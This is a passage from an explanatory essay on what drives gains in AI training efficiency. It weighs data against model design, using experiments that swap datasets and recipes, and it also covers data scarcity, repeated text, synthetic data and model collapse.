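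**Missing post-training compute.** Developers publish little about how much compute they use after pretraining. Most of the newer estimates therefore include some of the benefits of reinforcement learning but not all of the compute it used, which overstates software progress. Scher thinks post-training used less than a tenth as much compute as pretraining for the vast majority of the models he studied, though not for Grok 4. The 2024 study leaves out the benefits of post-training as well, so it understates total progress.

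*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) partially checks these estimates of training efficiency against the falling cost of running models. It finds that the gain left after accounting for cheaper hardware is close to the 2.7-fold a year from the 2024 study. The agreement is encouraging, but both rates combine improvements in data and algorithms.

Anson Ho, who led the studies of 2024 and 2025, weighed most of these problems in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI. His best guess is that the efficiency of all training, including post-training, improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He adds that the answer might change from one day to the next. In one of his examples, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, which works out to a lower rate of 2-fold to 5-fold a year. A rate of several-fold a year seems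 well supported, but the case for 10-fold is much weaker.

### A millionfold gain between similar models

Ho finds his own estimate puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved 10-fold a year, the newer model's methods should be about a million times more efficient. But both models are transformers, and although DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses different versions of attention and encodes word positions differently, it is hard to see how these changes could produce a million-fold gain.

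Ho's two possible explanations, published by Epoch AI, are that much of the gain came from better data and that some innovations help more as compute grows. The second explains less here than it does for the whole period since 2012, because its most important example is the move from LSTMs to transformers, and GPT-2 was already a transformer. The remaining larger gains discussed earlier are the Chinchilla correction, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was worth about 10-fold at the 2025 frontier, and mixture-of-experts models, for which the higher estimates were 7-fold and 20-fold. Together they come to between 70-fold and 200-fold. Better data and everything else would have to supply the remaining factor of 5,000 or more, far more than any controlled comparison of pretraining datasets has found.

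A simpler possibility is that 10-fold a year is too high for the whole period. At 3-fold a year, the gain over the same six years would be about 650-fold, and data and smaller innovations would need to contribute only a factor of 3 to 9. Ho thinks progress may have sped up with the recent growth of post-training, so 10-fold could be right for recent years even if the average since 2019 was much lower. He is also unsure that better data can explain the fast estimates, since some come from studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

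None of the estimates can show how much of the gain came from data. Suppose one laboratory filters its text and another changes its optimiser, and each then needs half as many tokens to reach the same loss. In the 2024 formula, both changes raise h, the growth in the value of each token, by the same amount. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish better data from better use of data. The benchmark studies have the same problem, because b rises for either reason. In the study by Mertens and colleagues, a company's advantage may lie in its datasets and teacher models as much as in its engineering.

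The 2024 study counts the quantity of data separately. In its comparison between the network from 2012 and GPT-3, more text accounts for 32% of the improvement, and more efficient use of each token for another 17%. If data progress includes both more text and better text, its share could be anywhere from 32% to 49%, depending on how much of the 17% comes from better text. Ho later reported that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the efficiency gain from tokens to parameters, so even this range is uncertain. Reliably separating the contributions of data and algorithms requires experiments that train old and new designs on both old and new data.

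## What happens when data and model design are swapped

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han trained small language models on every combination of model design and dataset from seven successive years, then compared how well the models answered questions. They estimate that six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for six years of better model design.

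The design is close to the one Millidge had proposed in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. The main difference is that Patel and Han used public collections of web text, whereas Millidge also wanted to use a dataset like Qwen3's, which includes synthetic text.

### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimiser, the initial parameter values and the learning-rate schedule. The oldest recipe is from GPT-2 and the newest is from OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Between those two models, developers adopted rotary encoding, the SwiGLU activation function, better optimiser settings and several ways of keeping the numbers inside a network from growing too large.

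The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has only about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, starts from a scrape of the whole web and keeps the pages that a classifier predicts will improve a model's performance.

Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations once, using 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. They also trained models at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP to see how scores rise with compute. Each point had at least three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, these budgets correspond to models of roughly 30 million to 290 million parameters. The largest runs used about a fifty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute.

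Every model used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context length of 2,048 tokens. For each combination and budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from its own dataset. Because they also tuned model size for the older recipes, the gains credited to model design exclude the Chinchilla correction, which would have been small at this scale.

A badly chosen learning rate can make a good design look poor. Patel and Han tested several rates at five combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a formula to predict the best rate for other runs. For OLMo-2, they used the rates Ai2 had published for small models. They checked that their chosen rates were close to the best at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, but they expect the true uncertainty about model design to be larger than their error bars.

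They measured performance with a set of ten multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) put the set together in *OLMES* so that researchers would all test models in the same way. One school science question asks what the Earth's core is mainly made of and offers basalt, iron, magma and quartz. Very small models are bad at answering with a letter, so for them the scoring program instead puts each answer after the question and checks which one the model assigns the highest probability, usually adjusting for answer length.

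Gu and colleagues list published scores for the same Llama 3 model on the same science test that range from 60% to 79%, depending largely on which of the two methods the testers used. The questions offer between two and five answers, so guessing would give an average of about 33% across the ten benchmarks. A score of 40% is only about seven percentage points above that.

### Reading the multipliers off the curves

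Patel and Han read each multiplier off the curves of score against compute by finding the least compute at which the newer version matched the older one's score. With a multiplier of 12, training on the new dataset takes 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to match the score the old one gives with 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ranges in the table extend one standard deviation to either side.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Range per year | Gain over six years | Range over six years |
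|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 1.51 | 1.45 to 1.57 | 12.0 | 9 to 15 |
| Model recipe | 1.24 | 1.19 to 1.29 | 3.7 | 2.8 to 4.6 |
| Both, measured together | 1.57 | 1.49 to 1.65 | about 15 | 11 to 20 |

Patel and Han summarise the first two rows by saying that data contributed 3.24 times as much compute efficiency as models (12.0 divided by 3.7). On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 2.48 of the total 3.79, or about two thirds, and model design for one third.

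Progress was uneven from year to year. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources such as biomedical papers, computer code and patents, gave much worse results than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han were not surprised, because most of that material is little help with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than GPT-2's at the four smaller budgets but worse at the largest, which may be noise. Starting the comparison from the Pile, as Millidge suggested, would have shown an even larger gain from data.

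### Do the two gains multiply?

Patel and Han conclude that the gains from data and model design are mostly independent, so a developer can benefit from a new dataset without adopting a new recipe, and vice versa. They fitted the grid of 49 scores with a formula that assigns a fixed number of points to each dataset and each recipe and adds the two. It explained 88% of the variation. The other 12% is a mixture of interactions and noise, which they can't separate with only one run per combination.

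If the compute gains from better data and the newer recipe were independent, changing both would give a gain of 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44. The measured gain was only about 15. Since better data alone gives 12, the newer recipe seems to add a factor of just 1.25 once the data has improved.

The 88% figure doesn't rule this out, because a formula that adds points can fit well even when one improvement mostly cancels the benefit of another. Here is an invented example:

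| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 36% | 40% |
| New recipe | 38% | 40.5% |

The new recipe adds two points on the old data but only half a point on the new data, so its benefit is three quarters smaller on the new data. The best additive formula still explains 96% of the variation between these four scores.

Patel and Han do not discuss the gap between 15 and 44, so the possible explanations below are inferences from their figures and methods.

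**Noise** could account for some of the gap. If the errors in the three estimates are independent, the gap is about 2.4 standard deviations, which would be unusual by chance. But the error bars for model design are probably too narrow, as Patel and Han say, so noise may contribute more than this suggests.

**Extrapolation** is a weaker candidate. Patel and Han had to extrapolate the multipliers for GPT-NeoX and the Pile because the curves did not reach the required score within the tested range. But the yearly rates of 1.51 and 1.24 are the sixth roots of 12.0 and 3.7, so poor estimates for the years between the first and last would not affect them.

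Patel and Han tested for independence in points but measured the gains in compute, so the shape of the score curve matters. Even if two improvements always add the same number of points, their compute multipliers will multiply only if each tenfold increase in compute also adds a constant number of points. If scores rise faster at small budgets, the combined multiplier will be lower than the product. But to explain the whole gap, the curve would have to be about six times steeper just below 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP than above it, which is hard to believe, especially since scores tend to level off near the guessing rate in very small models.

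More likely, the newer recipe **helps less in smaller runs**. By itself, it needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the older recipe at 10¹⁹. Combined with the newer data, it needed only about 6.7 × 10¹⁷, but the two gains would have multiplied fully only if it had needed 2.3 × 10¹⁷. Some of the changes since GPT-2 may do little in runs that small. If so, the recipe is a scale-dependent innovation, and the factor of 3.7 understates its value in larger runs.

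Better data and better recipes may also solve some of the same problems. For example, Patel and Han's version of GPT-3 became unstable during training on the Pile. Later recipes include several changes that make training more stable, but cleaner text might also have prevented some of the instability. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall among changes to the model alone.

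The gap also makes the two-thirds figure less certain. Suppose Patel and Han measured each separate gain with the other factor at its 2019 version. If a developer changes the data first, data accounts for a factor of 12 out of the total gain of 15, or 92% on a logarithmic scale. If the developer changes the recipe first, the recipe accounts for a factor of 3.7 and data for the remaining factor of 4, which makes data's share 52%. Data contributes more than half in either order, so the finding that it contributed more than the recipe at this scale is more reliable than any exact share.

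### Improvements that only large models need

Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design hardly mattered. They think it mattered mainly because it made much larger amounts of compute usable, by removing problems that appear only as models, passages and computer clusters grow. They link to *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), where Millidge makes this argument in detail. The essay complements Millidge's case for data by explaining why architecture could be essential and still have a small multiplier.

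One of Millidge's examples is a change called QK norm, which OLMo-2 uses. In attention, a transformer scores each pair of tokens by multiplying two lists of numbers, the query and the key, entry by entry and adding the products. It then takes the exponential of each score to set how much weight each earlier token gets. To concentrate on a few relevant tokens, the model has to learn larger queries and keys, and the exponential magnifies the differences between scores. In a large model, the resulting values can exceed the range the processor can represent, and the loss suddenly jumps. QK norm rescales the queries and keys to prevent this. Millidge says it has little effect on loss in small models but is vital for training large ones.

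The experiment therefore measures almost no benefit from QK norm. If the older design had failed completely at a larger scale, the experiment also could not have produced a meaningful compute multiplier, because a multiplier makes sense only if the older design would reach the same performance with enough compute.

Other improvements reduce computing demands that the experiment doesn't measure. To produce each new token, a transformer has to read stored keys and values for all the earlier ones, and moving these numbers out of memory can take longer than the arithmetic. Grouped-query attention, which Meta used in Llama 3, lets several parts of the attention mechanism share the same keys and values. This makes long passages practical, but it doesn't reduce the training compute needed to reach a given test score. The experiment also uses a fixed tokenizer and short passages, which exclude further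 gains.

Mixture-of-experts models are perhaps the most important omission from Patel and Han's list of changes between GPT-2 and OLMo-2. Millidge estimates that the largest ordinary transformers have hundreds of billions of parameters, while the largest mixture-of-experts models have about 10 trillion. Earlier studies found multipliers between 2 and 20 for mixture-of-experts models, so including them might have substantially raised the share of progress attributed to model design.

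### Does clean data matter less to a large model?

Patel and Han think their result may also overstate the value of data for large models. Removing useless details from the training text helps a small model more than a large one, because the small model has less room to store them. Laboratories also train models on up to 100 times Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, to make them cheaper to run. If they filtered too strictly, they would have to train on the same text dozens of times.

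*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter, which produced the best DataComp-LM dataset, kept only 2% of the sample. They trained models of different sizes on each of the six datasets, repeating the text as often as needed. The unfiltered sample gave the worst loss when compute was low, but the best loss when compute was highest and the model had at least 330 million parameters.

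Mohri and colleagues added web documents with all their words in random order to the training data, and even this damaged text eventually improved large models with 330 million parameters. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together, which may be enough to teach a model that the two are related.

These results support the direction of Patel and Han's warning, but they don't show that filtering has stopped helping the largest models. The larger the pool of text, the more compute a model needs before unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. A billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. Mohri and colleagues project that the full DataComp-LM pool of 240 trillion tokens would start to outperform RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered version,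 at around 10³⁰ FLOP. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,000 times less.

The amount of available text matters as well as the size of the model. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) reports that, in its experiments, adding lower-quality text worked better than repeating a very small amount of the best text, but the difference shrank as the supply grew. A few repetitions do little harm. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained on four passes through 570 billion high-quality tokens. Its developers chose this over a single pass through a larger, lower-quality collection because of their own earlier results. Moderate filtering therefore still looks worthwhile for large models, even if very strict filtering doesn't.

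The experiment may also understate the value of newer datasets. They are valuable partly because they contain far more text, an advantage the experiment could hardly measure. At Chinchilla's ratio, even the largest runs needed only about 6 billion tokens, so OpenWebText, with 9 billion, was big enough. A run the size of Chinchilla's would have had to repeat OpenWebText more than 150 times. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because of its size.

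### The choice of test

One reader of the essay objected that Patel and Han should have compared the models by perplexity, as researchers usually do after pretraining. The objection has some merit, since Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says that it can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. Patel and Han accepted noisier results to avoid perplexity, because it favours models whose training data resembles the test text.

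They could have reduced this problem by measuring loss on several texts. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss on ordinary web pages, educational web pages and machine-written text, and found the same pattern on each. A similar check would show whether newer datasets improve text prediction in general or mainly question answering.

It would probably also reduce the share credited to data, if Byrnes is right that better text improves benchmark scores more than perplexity. Saada and colleagues (2025), whom Mohri and colleagues cite, found that filtering text with a quality classifier can raise benchmark scores without lowering loss even on high-quality text. UltraFineWeb uses this general kind of classifier.

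The metric can change the ranking of model recipes too. GPT-NeoX's recipe scored below GPT-2's on the ten benchmarks at the largest budget but had a lower loss on educational web pages. *ArchSpace* (2026) reports a similar conflict in models with about a billion parameters. All the pretraining runs finished within 1% of the lowest loss, yet the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score.

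Data might matter even more on harder benchmarks. The ten used here are easy by current standards, and Patel and Han expect that quite different work on datasets would improve results on tests of programming or problem-solving. Laboratories have put a lot of effort into training material for those skills. The two-thirds share is specific to simple question answering, and could be too high for predicting ordinary text and too low for programming.

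### From small runs to the frontier

The measured gain of 1.57-fold a year is well below most estimates from published models. Patel and Han compare it with a rate of threefold a year. Much of the difference probably comes from what the experiment left out, including longer passages, better tokenizers and improvements that need more compute.

The figure for model design agrees better with other evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes separately estimates progress in learning algorithms since 2018 at about 30% a year, close to the 24% that Patel and Han found. If both estimates are roughly right, ordinary improvements to the transformer have been fairly slow, and faster progress must come from data, from innovations that depend on scale or from post-training.

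The experiment also covers only some kinds of data progress. Most of the datasets are different selections from the same web crawl. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, material written by experts or newly collected sources, and they note that many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning. Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, and the experiment does not help explain why.

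Whether data also leads at the frontier depends on how each multiplier changes with compute. Suppose the multiplier for data stays at 12. If the multiplier for model design grows by 12% with every tenfold increase in compute, as Chen and colleagues found for deepening a network during training, it will rise from 3.7 at 10¹⁹ FLOP to only about 7 at 10²⁵. If it doubles with every tenfold increase, which is still slower than the growth of the transformer's lead over the LSTM, it will overtake data by 10²¹ FLOP. Patel and Han list a larger version of the experiment first among their ideas for future research. Runs of 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP would be enough to distinguish these two cases.

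## What self-supervised pretraining contributed, and whether its data can run out

Every model in Patel and Han's experiment learned by predicting the next token, so the experiment could not measure how much that objective has contributed to progress. Its contribution is unusually hard to classify as data or algorithms, because next-token prediction is an algorithmic idea whose main effect was to turn a vast amount of existing text into training data.

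### How text supplies its own answers

Take the sentence "The kettle was empty, so Maria filled it with water." The model receives everything before the last word, gives each candidate a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. An invented example with four candidates shows what happens next:

| Candidate | Probability | Correction to its score | Probability after a small step |
|---|---|---|---|
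| tea | 50% | −0.50 | 48% |
| water | 20% | +0.80 | 22% |
| milk | 20% | −0.20 | 20% |
| juice | 10% | −0.10 | 10% |

The right word's score rises in proportion to the gap between its probability and 1, and each wrong word's score falls in proportion to its own probability. The last column applies a tenth of each correction, which lowers the loss on this word from 1.61 to 1.52. In practice, the training program adjusts the model's parameters rather than adjusting the scores directly. Because the model uses the same parameters for every text, this also changes its predictions for other sentences.

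A model that only associates kettles with tea will keep getting sentences like this wrong. It can reduce its loss on them by learning what people put in kettles, and on other sentences by learning grammar, history or arithmetic.

In supervised learning, by contrast, people provide the answers. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs that people had sorted into 1,000 categories. Each label carries at most about 10 bits of information and teaches only the distinctions the designers chose. A thousand-token article provides about a thousand answers without anyone labelling it. Even at one cent per label, labelling the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on would have cost $3 billion.

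By the rough test from the opening section, the switch from labels to raw text was algorithmic progress, because a trillion unlabelled words would have been useless to a developer whose training method required labels. After the switch, developers could improve their models simply by adding text, and those gains count as data progress. But as with Google's trillion words, the text was of little use without fast computers and a suitable network, so the only sensible choice is to give joint credit for the original leap.

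### From a million images to trillions of tokens

Far more data became usable once labels were no longer necessary. BERT learned from books and Wikipedia articles, and later models from much of the web. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of its two models.

| Year | Model | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet | 1.2 million labelled images |
| 2018 | BERT | 3.3 billion words |
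| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens |
| 2024 | Llama 3 | 15 trillion tokens |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) warns that images and words are different units, so comparisons work only within one type of data. Token counts can also include repeated text. Still, published token counts grew more than 3,000-fold in under six years from BERT to Llama 3, and have only about doubled since.

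### Does pretraining transfer to other tasks?

Pretraining mattered largely because it taught models to do more than continue web pages. GPT-3 provided the first famous evidence of this. In OpenAI's tests, it added three-digit numbers correctly about a third of the time with no examples in its prompt, and about four fifths of the time with 50.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much task data pretraining can replace. They pretrained transformers on English text, then fine-tuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on Python alone, and calculated how much extra Python these would have needed to reach the same loss. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

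D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of Python data that pretraining replaced, D_F is the amount used in fine-tuning (both in characters), and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives about 140 million characters of Python replaced by pretraining, or 470 times what the model saw. The curves that Hernandez and colleagues measured show a benefit of about 1,000 times in this case, so the formula is only approximate. Pretraining helps most where task data is scarcest. With ten times as much Python, the amount replaced grows by only half under the formula, and the benefit falls to about 70 times.

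Pretraining also made larger models worth building for such tasks. With a fixed amount of Python, models trained from scratch eventually stopped improving as they grew, while pretrained ones kept improving. Extending the formula to a model of GPT-3's size suggests that, for a model that had seen only one character of Python, pretraining on text was equivalent to about 370 million characters of it. Hernandez and colleagues speculated that this might explain why large models learn so well from a few examples.

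However, pretraining hurt very small models that had plenty of Python data, perhaps because it had settled their parameters into patterns that were hard to change. The experiments covered only one target, Python, and most comparisons left out the compute used in pretraining.

Later work has extended these results from 2020 and 2021. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) proposed measuring the "transfer gap" between pretraining data and a task to determine when a developer would gain more from collecting task data than from pretraining on more general data. In *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025), the amount of pretraining data affected results on new vision tasks the most, followed by model size and then the amount of fine-tuning data. *ATLAS* (2025) found that scaling laws for multilingual models fit better when they account for how much training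 in one language helps with another.

Better pretraining still doesn't guarantee better results on downstream tasks. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) describes models trained on up to 42 billion tokens of chemical data. Pretraining loss fell steadily as models and datasets grew, but on some tasks the loss did not predict performance.

### Prediction, compression and intelligence

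One explanation for why guessing the next word teaches a model so much is that prediction is equivalent to compression (see the opening section), and compressing a text well requires finding the patterns behind it. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces the link between prediction and compression back to Claude Shannon's work in 1948. Since 2006, the Hutter Prize has rewarded people for compressing Wikipedia text, on the theory that doing it well requires intelligence.

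Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the candidate words in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual word, divides that part among the candidates for the next word, and so on. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole text, and a wider interval takes fewer digits to specify. A word with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so "water" in the kettle example takes 2.3 bits before the training step and 2.2 after it.

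The stronger claim that compression underlies intelligence needs evidence. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) cites Ilya Sutskever among the researchers who have used compression to explain why learning without labels works. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that language models trained only on text could compress images and audio about as well as standard compressors. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reported that average benchmark scores rise almost in a straight line as models get better at compressing text.

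One objection is that the compressed size should include the model, since nobody can decode the text without it. Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion training tokens take up about 5.6 terabytes as plain text. At the model's predicted loss, they would compress to about 500 gigabytes, plus about 140 for the parameters, which is still only about a ninth of the original size. The same model would be useless for compressing a single gigabyte of Wikipedia, because its parameters take up far more space than the text. One reply to the objection is that the receiver could rebuild the model by running the training program while decoding, so nobody would have to send the parameters.

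A more serious objection is that average loss gives every token equal weight, while a task may depend on very few of them. Suppose a thousand-token solution depends on one token, and a better model raises that token's probability from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.002, but the answer changes from usually wrong to usually right. People also predict next tokens worse than even small language models, although they reason far better. Compression is a good measure of what a model has learned from its text, but these examples suggest that it is not the same as intelligence.

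### How much text is left

Pretraining can use unlabelled text, but people still have to write it. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year, while pretraining compute quadruples each year.

The best-known forecast of when the supply will run out is *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). It starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each. After allowing for uncertainty, this gives a median of 510 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that between 10% and 40% of the text was good enough to train on, and that repeating it in training could make it worth three to five times as much. Their central estimate of the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens (for example, a fifth of 510 trillion, multiplied by three),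 with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Training datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and the largest held around 10 trillion tokens. The forecast was that, if this trend continued, a single training run would use the whole stock of text in about 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, and in the most extreme scenario it would run out in 2025.

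That extreme scenario doesn't seem to have happened. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have taken the largest datasets to about 58 trillion tokens by 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 33 trillion, although several leading laboratories keep their figures secret. That is about a ninth of the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, or a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of unique text in the example above. If datasets resumed their earlier growth, the largest would reach 300 trillion tokens in about two and a half years. At the slower pace since Llama 3, it would take five to six years. The forecast of 2026 to 2032 therefore still looks reasonable, but the later half of the range now seems more likely.

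In 2022, the same team wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, because they assumed that about half of it had to come from books, papers and other curated sources. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated text, which made the estimated stock five times larger. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text increased the estimate by another factor of two to five. The estimate grew without anyone discovering new text, so the size of the stock depends partly on how well developers can use it.

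Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human data, and Sutskever has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes this. Most text is not on the public web, and Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. But using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and would seriously violate people's privacy. Hiring people to write more is not promising either, because ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

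Data shortages are already severe outside ordinary English prose. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists other languages, good code, mathematics and medicine among the areas where data is scarce.

### Reading the same text again

The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train for more than one epoch, or pass through the dataset. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. A model trained for four epochs on a dataset of 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion unique tokens.

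They fitted a formula in which each repetition is worth a little less than the one before. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15)).

| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0U | 1.0U |
| 4 | 4.0U | 3.7U |
| 16 | 16.0U | 10.5U |
| 64 | 64.0U | 15.8U |

Under this formula, repeating a dataset can never make it worth more than 16 times its size in new data. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding Python code to English text doubled the effective number of tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

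The formula overestimates the value of heavy repetition because it treats an extra pass as never harmful. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found that about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. A second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text, but the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after four to ten passes. Models with more training tokens per parameter tolerated more passes.

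They found that the harm from repetition depends mainly on the number of extra passes times the number of parameters, divided by the number of unique tokens. A larger model trained on the same text therefore tolerates fewer passes. The best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. If the text grows along with the model, the best number hardly changes.

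Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, reached the conflicting result that repetition became less valuable as tokens per parameter rose. Chai and Xiong blame that study's method, which infers the value of repeated text from a fitted formula, so small errors in the fit can produce large errors in the estimate. They instead compared each run with measured results from single-pass training, which seems more reliable. But neither study used a model larger than about 2 billion parameters, so the right number of passes for a frontier model remains uncertain.

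### Text written by models

AI models can produce almost unlimited text. According to a 2024 report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models alone were generating 100 billion words a day. But training on such text may gradually destroy information, a process called model collapse.

Suppose a fact appears in one out of every thousand documents, and each new model trains on a thousand documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of the first thousand mentions the fact. A model trained without the fact can't pass it on, so rare knowledge tends to disappear over successive generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable when each generation trains only on synthetic data, but that keeping a high enough share of real data prevents it.

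*Context Collapse* (2026) notes that researchers use "model collapse" for several different problems. It also describes a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Practical results have been much better than this theory suggests. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on synthetic text need not make a large model worse, although training on machine-written textbooks did produce some signs of collapse.

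In the most surprising success, Kim and colleagues trained a model with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, had it generate new text, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the real and synthetic text together. The new model did better than the first, even though the process added no outside information. One theory is that the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns directly from the real text. Including the real text was essential for avoiding collapse.

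Rewriting existing documents is a more common approach. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, the improvement from simple rephrasing levelled off at about 32 versions of each document. Joining the versions into one long document, or inserting explanations between its parts, helped more and showed less sign of levelling off. However, the rewriting model, Llama 3.1 8B, had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the improvement may come from that training. The researchers think their results do not depend entirely on this, but they did not train a rewriting model from scratch to test it.

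Larger models may also benefit less. Qin and colleagues trained models with up to 600 million parameters and project that paraphrasing would stop helping at around 7 billion. That is a long extrapolation, and it conflicts with the gains that *BeyondWeb* reported for an 8-billion-parameter model. The Living Library, summarising Stanford's *AI Index 2026*, reports that mixing in synthetic text can speed up pretraining but has not produced better models than high-quality real text.

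Synthetic data is most dependable where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming. Discarding wrong answers adds information that the model's own output lacked. Most other writing can't be checked this way, so synthetic text can probably supplement human text but not replace it.

### Algorithms that save data

Better training methods can also get more out of a fixed amount of text. Kim and colleagues found the fivefold saving mentioned earlier when they limited themselves to 200 million tokens and assumed unlimited compute. With standard settings, models eventually got worse as they grew or trained on the same text more times, because they memorised it. Kim and colleagues fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every update. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one.

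They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Models that start from different random values tend to learn different patterns from the same text, so the averaged prediction is better than any single model's.

| Method | Lowest loss | Data efficiency, projected | Data efficiency, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Stronger weight decay | 3.43 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
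| Averaging many models as well | 3.17 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

The losses in the last two rows are projections for infinitely large models or groups of models. The measured figures are for a single model with 1.4 billion parameters and a group of five such models. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, but a single small model trained on text generated by an eight-model group kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

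The methods also worked on a model that had already been pretrained. Kim and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. By repeating the text and averaging eight copies of the model, they reached 40.6% on three mathematics tests. The same model scored 39.2% after ordinary training on 73 billion tokens.

Other methods bring smaller gains. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that hiding random parts of the input during training helped about as much as training on 1.3 times as much text. Researchers can compare such ideas on the slowrun, which limits entrants to 100 million tokens (*Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, 2026).

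### When the scarce input changes

These methods would have wasted money when GPT-3 was new, because a developer with plenty of text available could have got a better model far more cheaply by collecting more of it. By the 6ND shortcut, training Kim and colleagues' five-model group took thousands of times as much compute as a Chinchilla-style run on the same text. The method would look like a large step backwards if measured by its compute multiplier, the usual measure of algorithmic progress.

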